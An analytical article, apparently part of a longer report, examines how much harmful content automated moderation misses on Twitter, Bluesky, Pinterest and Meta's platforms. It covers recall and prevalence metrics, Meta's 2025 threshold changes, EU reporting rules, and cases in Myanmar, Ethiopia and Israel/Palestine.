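Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if the best model did not score it in the top 1% of tweets. Political hate, such as a German tweet calling the Greens "vermin", was over-represented among the misses in ten of the twelve samples, and gender-based hate in seven. Religious hate was under-represented in ten, and racial hate in eight. The models also missed more of the ambiguous tweets, which only some annotators had called hateful.

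Some of the political misses reflect a difference in rules. Political hate made up 66% of the hate in the German sample, but Twitter's policy, as the 2026 follow-up applied it, protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender, and doesn't list political groups. Under that policy, 0.25% of German tweets were hateful, compared with 1.0% in HateDay. A model that doesn't flag the tweet about the Greens may be applying a narrower rule. The difference in rules can't explain the missed gender-based hate, which both definitions cover.

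Under the narrower definition, the best models in the follow-up had an average precision of about 14% across the same twelve settings, compared with about 20% for the best models in HateDay. The drop was partly because a smaller share of posts counted as hate.

The mix of targets in academic hate speech datasets differs from the mix in real posts. In two-thirds of the settings, political hate made up a larger share of the hate in HateDay than of the academic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues compared the share of datasets about each type of target with that target's share of real hate in each setting. The more closely these shares matched, the higher the best model's average precision tended to be (correlation 0.76). They suggest that this is why models did better on Indian tweets (42.9%) than on American ones (12.3%), since religious hate is common both in India and in the datasets about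 India.

This explanation is reasonable, but the correlation comes from only twelve settings, and prevalence may account for part of it. Average precision rises with prevalence, and hate was more than three times as common in the Indian sample as in the American one.

The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance (−0.47). If anything, settings with more data did somewhat worse, but with only twelve settings the test could detect only a strong relationship. Local data can help within a single setting, as it did for XLM-T in Nigeria.

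### How much people would have to review

Since automatic removal would make so many mistakes, platforms can use the scores to choose which posts people read. Tonneau and colleagues calculated the workload as

share of posts to review = recall × prevalence / precision

Reviewing the top-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most settings. Reviewing 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most, but only 40% in Turkish. The earlier Nigerian study found more of the hate in the top 1% of tweets, 60%, but the gains from reviewing more tweets also slowed, with 76% in the top 10%.

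Reviewing more tweets brings quickly diminishing returns. Suppose that 0.7% of tweets are hateful, and that reviewing 1% of all tweets catches 30% of the hateful ones, while reviewing 10% catches 80%. About one in five of the first 1% reviewed would be hateful, compared with about one in 26 of the next 9%.

Ten per cent of a day's tweets was 19,300 in Kenya and 5.1 million in English. Moderators at large platforms review about 600 to 800 items a day, according to a report that the 2026 follow-up cites. If one person checked each tweet, Kenya would need 24 to 32 moderators each day, and English would need 6,400 to 8,500. Many platforms could afford the Kenyan team, but it would check for only one type of harm.

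A platform can reduce the work by first reviewing the posts that people are likely to see. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, two-thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the 11% with the most engagement received 80% of the early engagement with hate. The paper simulated a review queue based on each tweet's hate score and early engagement. For English, preventing 80% of engagement with hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, compared with 8.2% for reviewing 80% of hateful tweets. Across all eight languages, the costs were 7.9% and 16.6%.

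These estimates assume that three people review each tweet, each reading 100 tweets an hour, which probably overstates the labour. They also assume reviewers make no mistakes and act before more people see the post, which understates the harm that would remain. With the number of moderators Twitter reported having in 2023, the simulated queue prevented 24.5% of engagement with hate on average, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

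### What moderation caught on Twitter and Bluesky

Random samples can also measure a platform's actual moderation, including user reports and human decisions. In the 2026 Twitter study, 20.4% of hateful tweets were gone five months after posting, compared with about half of the tweets with adult content and 56% of the scams. These figures are upper limits on what the company removed, because users delete their own tweets too. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hate in the sample, compared with 8.2% of the others.

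Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can check both the posts it labels and the ones it doesn't. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, read 1,000 posts that the service had labelled in 2025 and 1,000 random posts. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels, but the service had labelled only 22.2% of the random posts they considered harmful.

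This is the clearest example of high precision with low recall on a live platform. The result doesn't show whether a threshold, the model or a shortage of reviewers caused it.

The recall figure is much less certain than the precision figure, because it depends on the number of harmful posts in the random sample of 1,000. If there were 45 and the service caught ten, the plausible range for recall would be about 12% to 36%. The paper's authors also annotated the posts themselves, and their view of what is harmful may be broader than Bluesky's.

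As on Twitter, the service handled sexual content better than abuse, at least in speed. It typically applied the "porn" label within about seven seconds and the "rude" label after more than eight days. Singh and colleagues take the long delays as a sign that people make those decisions.

### Finding rare harm with fewer labels

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of views that land on violating content, as Meta's reports do. Each day the system draws a sample in which posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be selected, which finds more harm for the same number of labels. The estimate then corrects for these unequal chances, so a post that was ten times as likely to be selected as another with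 the same number of views counts a tenth as much.

Every post has some chance of selection, even if its risk score is very low, so that the sample can include harm the scoring model misses. But a harmful post with a very low score gets a large weight, so one such post can move the day's estimate. When the estimate rises suspiciously, Pinterest sends the posts that affected it most to experts.

A language model labels the sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. It needs an extremely low false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views land on violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. They give a standard correction:

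true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here the false positive rate and the recall are those of the labeller, which experts estimate by checking a sample of its decisions.

Labelling errors also distort recall. Suppose 10 of 10,000 posts are harmful and a moderation model flags five of them and nothing else, so its recall is 50%. If a labeller finds all ten but also wrongly marks ten harmless posts as harmful, the model's recall will appear to be 5 out of 20, or 25%. Human annotators can make the same mistake, so when harm is this rare, low recall on a random sample can come partly from the labels. The 2026 Twitter study checked every post labelled harmful a second time, which removes many of these errors.

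## What platforms and regulators report

A platform could measure recall on its own service with random samples like Pinterest's, but few publish the result. Meta discloses more than most. In 2024, Wei and colleagues knew of only three platforms, Facebook, YouTube and Snap, that published any estimate of how much violating content stays visible. Meta also chose in January 2025 to remove less content automatically, and its reports show how each published measure changed afterwards.

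### Four measures that leave out recall

For each type of violation, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the amount of "content actioned", meaning the posts and comments that Meta removed or otherwise acted on. It also gives the proactive rate, which is the share of that content Meta found before anyone reported it, and prevalence, which is the share of views that were of violating content. Meta estimates prevalence by labelling a sample of what people saw. Since late 2025, Meta has also published enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. It estimates this by having people label a sample of its decisions. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement.

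Even together, these figures don't determine recall. Suppose two platforms each have 96 million views in a quarter, and every hateful post left up gets 50 views.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts published | 1,000 | 3,840 |
| Hateful posts removed | 40 | 2,880 |
| Of these, found before a user report | 39 | 2,808 |
| Harmless posts removed | 4 | 288 |
| Hateful posts left up | 960 | 960 |
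| Proactive rate | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Precision | 91% | 91% |
| Prevalence | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Recall | 4% | 75% |

The two differ only in the number of removals. An outsider who sees that B removed 72 times as many posts can't tell whether B has better software or more hateful users. Wei and colleagues make this objection to removal counts in general, since a count can rise because of more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy.

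The proactive rate is the easiest of these figures to misread. Facebook's rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) conceded that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The calculation leaves out harmful posts that neither software nor users found. The rate can also be high because users report little. In the first half of 2026, Meta found more than 97% of the child sexual exploitation content it acted on before anyone reported it, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). People who trade such material have no reason to report it, so the rate would be high even if the software missed a lot.

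Prevalence does respond to misses, because it counts views of posts that Facebook removed too late and of posts that nobody detected. Facebook (2019) chose it as the main measure for this reason. Outside advisers judged it reasonable (Facebook, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, 2019), and it is a good measure of how much harm people see. But it also falls when Meta shows doubtful posts to fewer people, when users post less hate, or when they watch more harmless videos, and none of these changes improves detection.

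### Estimates of what Facebook missed

In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, went public with internal company documents. One, quoted by the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, estimated that Facebook might be acting on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of content involving violence and incitement. The Wall Street Journal described the hate speech estimate as a share of views, which would make it similar to recall but weighted by how many people saw each post. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was above 97% at the time. Both hate speech figures can be right, as they are for Platform A.

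Facebook replied that month that the prevalence of hate speech, a measure of what people saw, had fallen by almost half. It added that the proactive rate does not count posts that Facebook shows to fewer people without removing them. This is a fair point about exposure, but it does not refute the low estimate.

The estimates are five years old, and Meta has since replaced much of the software, but its recent announcements contain hints about how much the older systems missed. Meta says that in early tests, new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If both worked through the same material, the reviewers caught less than half of the solicitation. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta's *Community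 Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to language models that closed "enforcement gaps". If so, between a fifth and just over a third of the earlier views of nudity and sexual activity were of content that a better model could find.

### Fewer removals from January 2025

Since January 2025, Meta has concentrated its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations. For milder violations, it relies more on user reports before acting. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company turned off systems that made too many mistakes, added layers of review before some removals and raised its thresholds. A higher threshold is the right choice if Meta now considers a wrongful removal worse, relative to a missed violation, than it used to. For teenagers, Meta kept the old approach to some milder harms and still hides bullying without waiting for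 a report.

Meta based its case for the change on the mistakes it was making. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten may not have broken its rules. It had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025 and cut them by more than 75% by the summer, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta first published global precision in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted that quarter, and less than 0.1% in error. At the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

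Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Post Millennial, a Canadian news site. Raising precision by one percentage point would spare millions of posts.

The figures are weaker evidence that the software's judgement improved. A company that removes 1% of posts, a tenth of them by mistake, has wrongly removed 0.1% of posts. Even if all of Meta's removals had been mistakes, the share would have been below 1%. The 0.1% figure is low mainly because Meta removes a small part of what people post, as any platform would.

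The drop in mistakes has a similar weakness. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, compared Meta's figures for the six months before and after the change. Automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Halving removals halves the number of mistakes even if precision stays the same. Meta's December 2024 estimate of one or two mistakes in ten corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%. Instagram's first published figure is within that range and Facebook's is just above it, so precision may have improved by several points or hardly at all.

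### How stable prevalence was

Meta also argues that prevalence stayed much the same in most areas while it removed less content. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The main exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook, where the change looks larger in a comparison of figures from successive reports.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
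|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months. Nobody outside Meta can say how much of that came from the higher thresholds, because Meta gives a different explanation almost every time and one of the largest jumps came partly from a new way of labelling. Meta does attribute the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. The share then fell by about a fifth in a single quarter at the end of 2025, which Meta credits to its detection software.

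Meta says the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025, but prevalence is too coarse a measure for this to be reassuring. By CCDH's count, automated systems removed 17.8 million fewer items in the six months after the change. "Hundreds of billions" of items a quarter means at least 400 billion in six months, so the drop equals less than 0.005% of everything posted. If all those items had been violations that stayed up and drew an average number of views, prevalence would have risen by less than 0.005 percentage points, and Meta publishes it in steps of 0.01 percentage points.

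SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, raises a different objection, that Meta changed its rules and its enforcement together. Prevalence counts only content that breaks the current rules, so a post that Meta newly permits drops out of the figure. If the new rules allow a fifth of what the old ones banned and prevalence stays at 0.05%, prevalence under the old rules would have risen by 25%, to about 0.063%. SMEX is right that the quarterly figures are not comparable for the policies that Meta rewrote.

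Meta says it measures prevalence by labelling a sample of everything people see. If so, the sample includes posts that no system flagged, so SMEX is wrong to suggest that prevalence looks low because Meta's systems now search for fewer violations. Meta could answer the valid part of SMEX's objection by labelling one sample under both sets of rules.

Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help it measure prevalence from the next reports on. Dobi and colleagues show that a labeller's false positives can inflate prevalence figures this small. For missed harm, false negatives are more worrying. If the AI that labels the sample resembles the AI that removes posts, both may miss the same slang, and the estimate of missed harm would leave out those posts. Having people who know the language label part of the sample would catch this.

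### Threats against members of Congress

To test the effect of the change from outside, CCDH collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments for *Safety Off*, published in June 2026. The comments were directed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, 50 from each party, in the six months before and after January 2025. CCDH classified them with two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* reports 24,000 abusive comments before the change and 78,000 after it.

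The total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun to recommend political content more widely. The last two columns below, calculated from the published counts, adjust for that growth.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
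| Hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The fourfold rise in threats that CCDH reports is therefore a rise of about 1.7 times per comment, and bullying did not become more common. The fourfold figure is relevant to a politician who reads the comments, but the rate per comment is better for judging Meta's moderation. The flat rate for bullying casts doubt on CCDH's explanation. Meta scaled back its searches for bullying too, and automated detection of it fell by 12% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Social Media Today. If weaker enforcement had been the main cause of the increase in abuse, bullying should have become more common along with threats and hate.

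Classification errors would hardly change the ratios if a similar share of the flags was wrong in both periods. CCDH checked the classifications by hand and found them about 79% accurate. That figure probably describes a sample that people checked. It can't be the share of all comments classified correctly, because the models flagged only about 1% of comments and cannot have been wrong about a fifth of all comments.

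Other things changed in January 2025 besides moderation. The earlier six months covered an election campaign and the later six the start of a new presidency. Wider recommendations also bring a politician's posts to more hostile strangers. CCDH had no comparison group, such as politicians in a country where Meta had left its enforcement alone, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from the higher thresholds. It does show thousands of probable misses. The comments included explicit calls to murder or hang lawmakers, the severe kind of violation Meta says it still looks for. Many of the examples CCDH cited disappeared shortly before publication, some of them eleven months or more after they were posted.

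Meta questioned the research's conclusions, said it needed to review the work in detail, and said the prevalence of hate speech was stable. Stable prevalence is compatible with the research findings because comments addressed to 100 politicians are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook.

A smaller study by the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, has a weaker baseline. It scored 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress with the ADL's own antisemitism classifier and with Perspective. The comments date from 1 January to 7 April 2025, and Meta announced its changes on 7 January, so the study has less than a week of comments from before the changes. Meta rejects the claim that its changes fuelled antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

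### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Meta's own reports leave these out. Platforms must publish them at least once a year, or every six months if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues warned that each company could choose the measure that made it look best, and argued that the term should mean precision and recall. They based this partly on the EU's AI Act, which also requires accuracy. The expert guidelines that inspired the AI Act say that plain accuracy may not be the most appropriate measure for every application. A draft of the Commission's reporting template asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate", but the regulation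 it adopted in late 2024 also requires precision and recall.

A company required to report recall must still decide what to count. It could measure recall against illegal content or against everything its own terms forbid, and over all visible posts or only those that users have reported. Counting only reported posts would leave out abuse in communities that seldom report anything. The Act covers only automated tools, so a post that the software missed still counts as a miss if a moderator later removed it. Wei and colleagues suggest extending the reporting duty to moderation as a whole.

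YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15% for late 2025, but these figures mean little without details of how YouTube calculated them. The recall is so low that it may depend more on which items YouTube counted than on what its software can detect. For instance, if a video that the software picks out for human review doesn't count as an automated detection, recall would be low however good the software was.

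Wei and colleagues showed that outsiders can do better on a small scale. They took December 2022 comments from six Reddit communities and looked for personal attacks in a sample of those still visible. A classifier sorted the comments into eight groups by how likely they were to be attacks, and the researchers labelled 50 from each group and weighted the results to represent all the comments. Reddit's public records don't show why moderators removed a comment, so the researchers assumed that every removal was a personal attack, which makes each recall figure an upper limit.

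| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.77% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.89% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.06% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.65% | 84% |

In r/politics, at most 0.77 attacks were removed for every 7.0 left up, so at most 10% (0.77 of 7.77) were removed. The figure for r/legaladvice is probably far too high, because its moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. These figures combine the work of volunteers and software, so they don't measure any one model, but they show that a few hundred labels can reveal very low recall where violations are common.

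Estimating how many violations a platform misses takes far more labels where violations are rare. Estimating the attacks left up in r/politics to within 20% takes about 1,400 randomly chosen comments, or about 1,000 with the sorting method. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a random sample would need about 190,000 labels, and a platform that reports by language would need that many for each language.

The Commission's regulation requires the largest platforms to report by language, which Meta doesn't do in its own reports, but only for the EU's official languages. These include Greek, German and Croatian, but not Arabic, Turkish, Serbian, Hindi or Swahili. Many people in the EU post in some of the excluded languages, and the experiments on new languages found some of the largest losses outside the official ones.

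Ofcom, the British regulator, also uses both terms in its codes of practice on illegal content, published in December 2024. It asks services that check images against databases of known child abuse material to set their software to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall. This guidance covers the configuration of one kind of software and creates no general duty to publish either figure. Separately, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require transparency reports from the largest services and decide what they contain, so it could ask for recall figures.

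### What outsiders cannot compute

Meta's figures allow an estimate of how many violating items it removed but not how many it left up, and recall depends on both. Its precision and its count of wrongful removals for the third quarter of 2025 imply at least 330 million correct removals on Facebook. If it left up the same number of violating items, recall was 50%, and if it left up 3 billion, recall was about 10%. Prevalence doesn't give the number left up because it measures views. In the Twitter study of random posts, most hateful tweets got no early engagement. If the violating posts that Facebook misses get as little attention, there are many more of them than their share of views suggests.

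A loss of recall in one language would be even harder to see. Suppose hate speech makes up 0.05% of all Facebook views, and one language accounts for 0.5% of all views. If detection failed in that language and hate speech there rose to ten times the usual level, global prevalence would rise from 0.05% to about 0.052%, which rounding would hide. Precision wouldn't reveal the loss either, because Meta samples several languages to produce a single worldwide figure. *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, a dataset of the company's published numbers, identifies each value by app, policy area, measure and quarter, but not by language or country.

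Outsiders also cannot tell why a particular post stayed up. To find out, they would need the scores that Meta's models gave to a sample of violating posts the models missed. If most of those scores were just under the threshold, the choice Meta made in January 2025 would explain the misses. If they were mixed in with the scores of harmless posts, the models would be failing to detect the harm. Meta could draw this sample from its prevalence measurements, which already include labelled violations that its systems missed, but it publishes neither the scores nor the thresholds.

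## Documented cases of harmful posts left online

UN investigations, leaked documents and Meta's answers to outside reviewers help explain why a few harmful posts stayed up. A post can stay up because no model covers its language, a model misjudged it, nobody who reads the language reviewed it, or the company chose a rule or priority that let it through. A better model would fix only some of these failures.

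These cases can show how much damage a miss may do, but not how often misses happen. A post is usually documented because someone noticed it and the consequences looked serious, while threats that software removes within seconds are rarely reported. Ten well-known misses in a country are therefore compatible with a recall of either 5% or 95% there.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In March 2018 a UN fact-finding mission told the Human Rights Council that incitement to violence was "rampant" and "unchecked", according to Time, and its chair spoke of the "determining role" of social media. Facebook had no employees in Myanmar. The mission's main report, quoted in The Western Journal's *UN Officials Blame Facebook for Helping Incite Genocide*, called Facebook "a useful instrument for those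 seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet.

The mission was more cautious than the headlines about how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and called for an independent examination of the question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide country-specific data on hate speech. Without those data, nobody could estimate what share of the hate speech Facebook had missed.

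According to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act". It also commissioned and paid for an assessment from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy, which kept editorial control. Facebook's summary, in Warofka's *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018), was that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite offline violence. A critic in Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" and thought news outlets were wrong to read it as a confession. BSR's own summary, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), also emphasises conditions in the country, including users' lack of experience in judging information online.

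UN investigators who analysed 43 Facebook pages found that Myanmar's military had secretly run a network of pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). A model that scores one post at a time can't detect who runs a page, so even a good Burmese classifier would have dealt with only part of the campaign.

The evidence therefore points more to missing staff and tools than to a badly set threshold, and the gaps lasted for years. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted test advertisements containing hate speech in Myanmar, and Facebook failed to detect it. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports 612 posts with serious hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok in one year of monitoring. Recall can't be calculated from that count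 because it excludes posts the platforms removed before the monitors could see them.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia's government fought a war against forces from the northern region of Tigray between November 2020 and November 2022. Facebook already considered the country at high risk of violence. An internal document from 2020, which Amnesty International (2023) reviewed, warned that "current mitigation strategies are not enough" to stop harmful content from spreading there.

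Other internal documents, which became public in 2021, describe the detection available at the time. *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally* (Culliford and Heath, 2021), a Reuters article, reported that employees had warned for years about weak enforcement in the countries where abusive posts were likely to do the most harm. As of 2020, Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages, according to TechCentral, which carried the story. Facebook therefore had no threshold it could lower to catch more hate speech in those languages, and depended on user reports and on reviewers who could read Amharic or Oromo.

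JURIST's *African newspaper 'The Continent' reports Facebook failed to contain hate speech* (2021) summarises documents showing that Facebook employees knew about a large disinformation network aligned with the Fano militia. Leaving it up was a failure of priorities that better detection wouldn't have changed.

The posts could also be hard for software to detect. In late October 2021 Dejene Assefa, an activist with more than 120,000 followers, called in Amharic for people to murder Tigrayans, according to Rest of World's *Why Facebook keeps failing in Ethiopia* (2021). The lines quoted in the article refer to neighbours and to ridding a forest of thorns. They contain no slur and don't name Tigrayans, so a filter built from a list of hateful words would probably have missed them.

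Facebook told CNN in 2021 that it had spent two years adding staff and now supported Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. To test the company's claim that it could detect Amharic hate speech automatically, Global Witness submitted 12 text ads in 2022 that called for the murder of Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people. Facebook approved them, and Meta later said it should not have. A week later, Global Witness submitted two more ads in Amharic, and Facebook approved those too, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Global Witness never published any of the ads.

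Facebook caught none of the 14 blatant examples, which is strong evidence of a serious weakness. If the ads were a random sample of such material, recall would very probably be below 20%. But the group chose the texts, and Facebook may check ads differently from ordinary posts.

In the best-known fatal case, attackers shot Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, in 2021 after hostile posts about him appeared on Facebook. His son, Abrham Meareg, believes that the posts contributed to the killing. Amnesty International also found that Meta responded slowly to user reports and refused to remove some of the reported content. Meta did not need a better classifier to find posts that users had already reported.

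Abrham Meareg, the researcher Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. They are seeking a victims' fund of about $2 billion, according to Fortune (2022), or $2.4 billion in later reports. They mainly argue that Facebook's recommendation systems promoted inciting posts, as Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024) explains. The case therefore concerns what Facebook chose to amplify as well as what it failed to catch.

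In April 2025, Kenya's High Court rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered there, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). The ruling allows the case to proceed but does not decide whether the posts caused the death or whether removing them sooner would have prevented it.

Meta continued to miss harmful posts after it expanded its language support. During protests in Ethiopia's Amhara region over the government's plan to dissolve a regional paramilitary force, a user called for violence and posted a photograph of a hotel with its address and the name of a general. Meta left the post up until the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, brought it to the company's attention, according to the Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024). The Board's decision shows that Meta's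 first judgement was wrong, but not whether software or a person made it.

### Hebrew and Arabic in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a war between Israel and Hamas. The Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta hired BSR, which published its findings in September 2022. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed some posts and wrongly left others up in both languages, but on balance had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew.

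| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes, but probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic | None |
| Reviewers | Too few for the surge, and posts may not have reached people who knew the dialect | Too few for the surge, after Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before |
| Greater problem, by BSR's account | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |

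BSR attributes the missed Hebrew posts largely to the lack of a classifier and the loss of staff. It attributes the excess removals in Arabic partly to the Arabic classifier's training data, which came from human reviewers' decisions. The reviewers may not have understood the dialect, so the classifier probably learned their mistakes.

Meta's policy also contributed. Meta bans praise of groups on its terrorist list, which draws on American law, and it made no exception for groups that also govern. Hamas governs Gaza, so Palestinians could break the rule by discussing their own government. A model that applied this rule perfectly would still have removed more Palestinian posts than Israeli ones. In one of the most visible mistakes, which did not involve a model, a contractor added the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, to a block list because it resembled the name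 of an armed group.

BSR could not determine how large either problem was, because Meta had no measure of missed violations and nobody had data on how common violations were in Israel or in the Palestinian territories. Meta's software found more suspected violations in Arabic than in Hebrew, but some of that gap could reflect a real difference between the posts. BSR based its explanation of the Hebrew misses on interviews and internal material, which are credible evidence of the cause but not of the rate.

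Some of the gravest allegations involve messages that moderation models could not reach. People whom BSR interviewed said that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Facebook's lack of a Hebrew classifier can't explain the alleged coordination there.

Meta later built a Hebrew classifier. *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (The Guardian, 2024) reported that Meta still had no "policy precision" score for Hebrew, although it had one for Arabic. Meta regularly uses this score to measure how often moderation decisions follow its rules. Meta replied that it had other ways to check Hebrew decisions, including Hebrew-speaking reviewers. In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 a system had been sending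 Arabic posts to reviewers likely to know the dialect. Meta also dropped the idea of tracking how common hate is against particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, for lack of resources, so it still can't say whether it misses more hate against one group than another.

### A lower threshold for one place

Companies rarely disclose their moderation thresholds, especially ones that differ by place. Hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Meta made its filters stricter, then tightened them again in the Palestinian territories only, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, a Wall Street Journal story based on internal documents (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023).

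Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta normally required 80% confidence before it hid a comment as hostile. Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in the region, which worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories, where hostile comments kept appearing. Meta said that more of the comments there broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere.

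The table shows how a classifier with calibrated scores and a d′ of 2 would perform at these thresholds if 5% of comments were hostile. Meta's real figures are not public. The second column comes from the rule that sets a threshold by how bad each type of error is.

| Threshold | Implied cost of wrongly hiding a comment | Hostile comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
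| 80% | 4 times that of a miss | 12% | 0.08% | 89% |
| 40% | Two-thirds that of a miss | 39% | 1.2% | 64% |
| 25% | One-third that of a miss | 53% | 2.7% | 51% |

On these assumptions, the lowest threshold catches over four times as many hostile comments as the normal threshold and hides about 35 times as many harmless ones.

Meta's explanation doesn't fully justify a separate threshold. If the scores were calibrated, a 40% threshold would already have hidden more comments where more of them were hostile. Lowering it to 25% there means accepting a worse trade-off for Palestinian commenters than for their neighbours. A lower threshold would make sense if the classifier scored hostile comments in Palestinian Arabic too low, and the Journal reported that Meta's tools struggled with the dialect. But a classifier that performs badly on a dialect also makes more mistakes on harmless comments, and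 BSR had warned Meta about this a year earlier.

Some Meta employees objected. One engineer worried that the change could introduce "a new bias into the system against Palestinian users", according to leaked messages in the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*. Meta confirmed the change to the BBC and said a spike in hateful content had made it necessary. It said it had since reversed the policies it adopted at the start of the war, but did not say when.

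The Oversight Board separately confirmed that Meta had lowered its thresholds for removing posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language, under four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds by 11 December 2023, according to the Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*.

That decision concerned a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Software removed it from Instagram and then rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored it, with a warning screen, once the Board took up the case. The lower threshold may not have caused this mistake, because Meta's classifiers had indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. The rule was also at fault, because it did not allow graphic footage shared to raise awareness.

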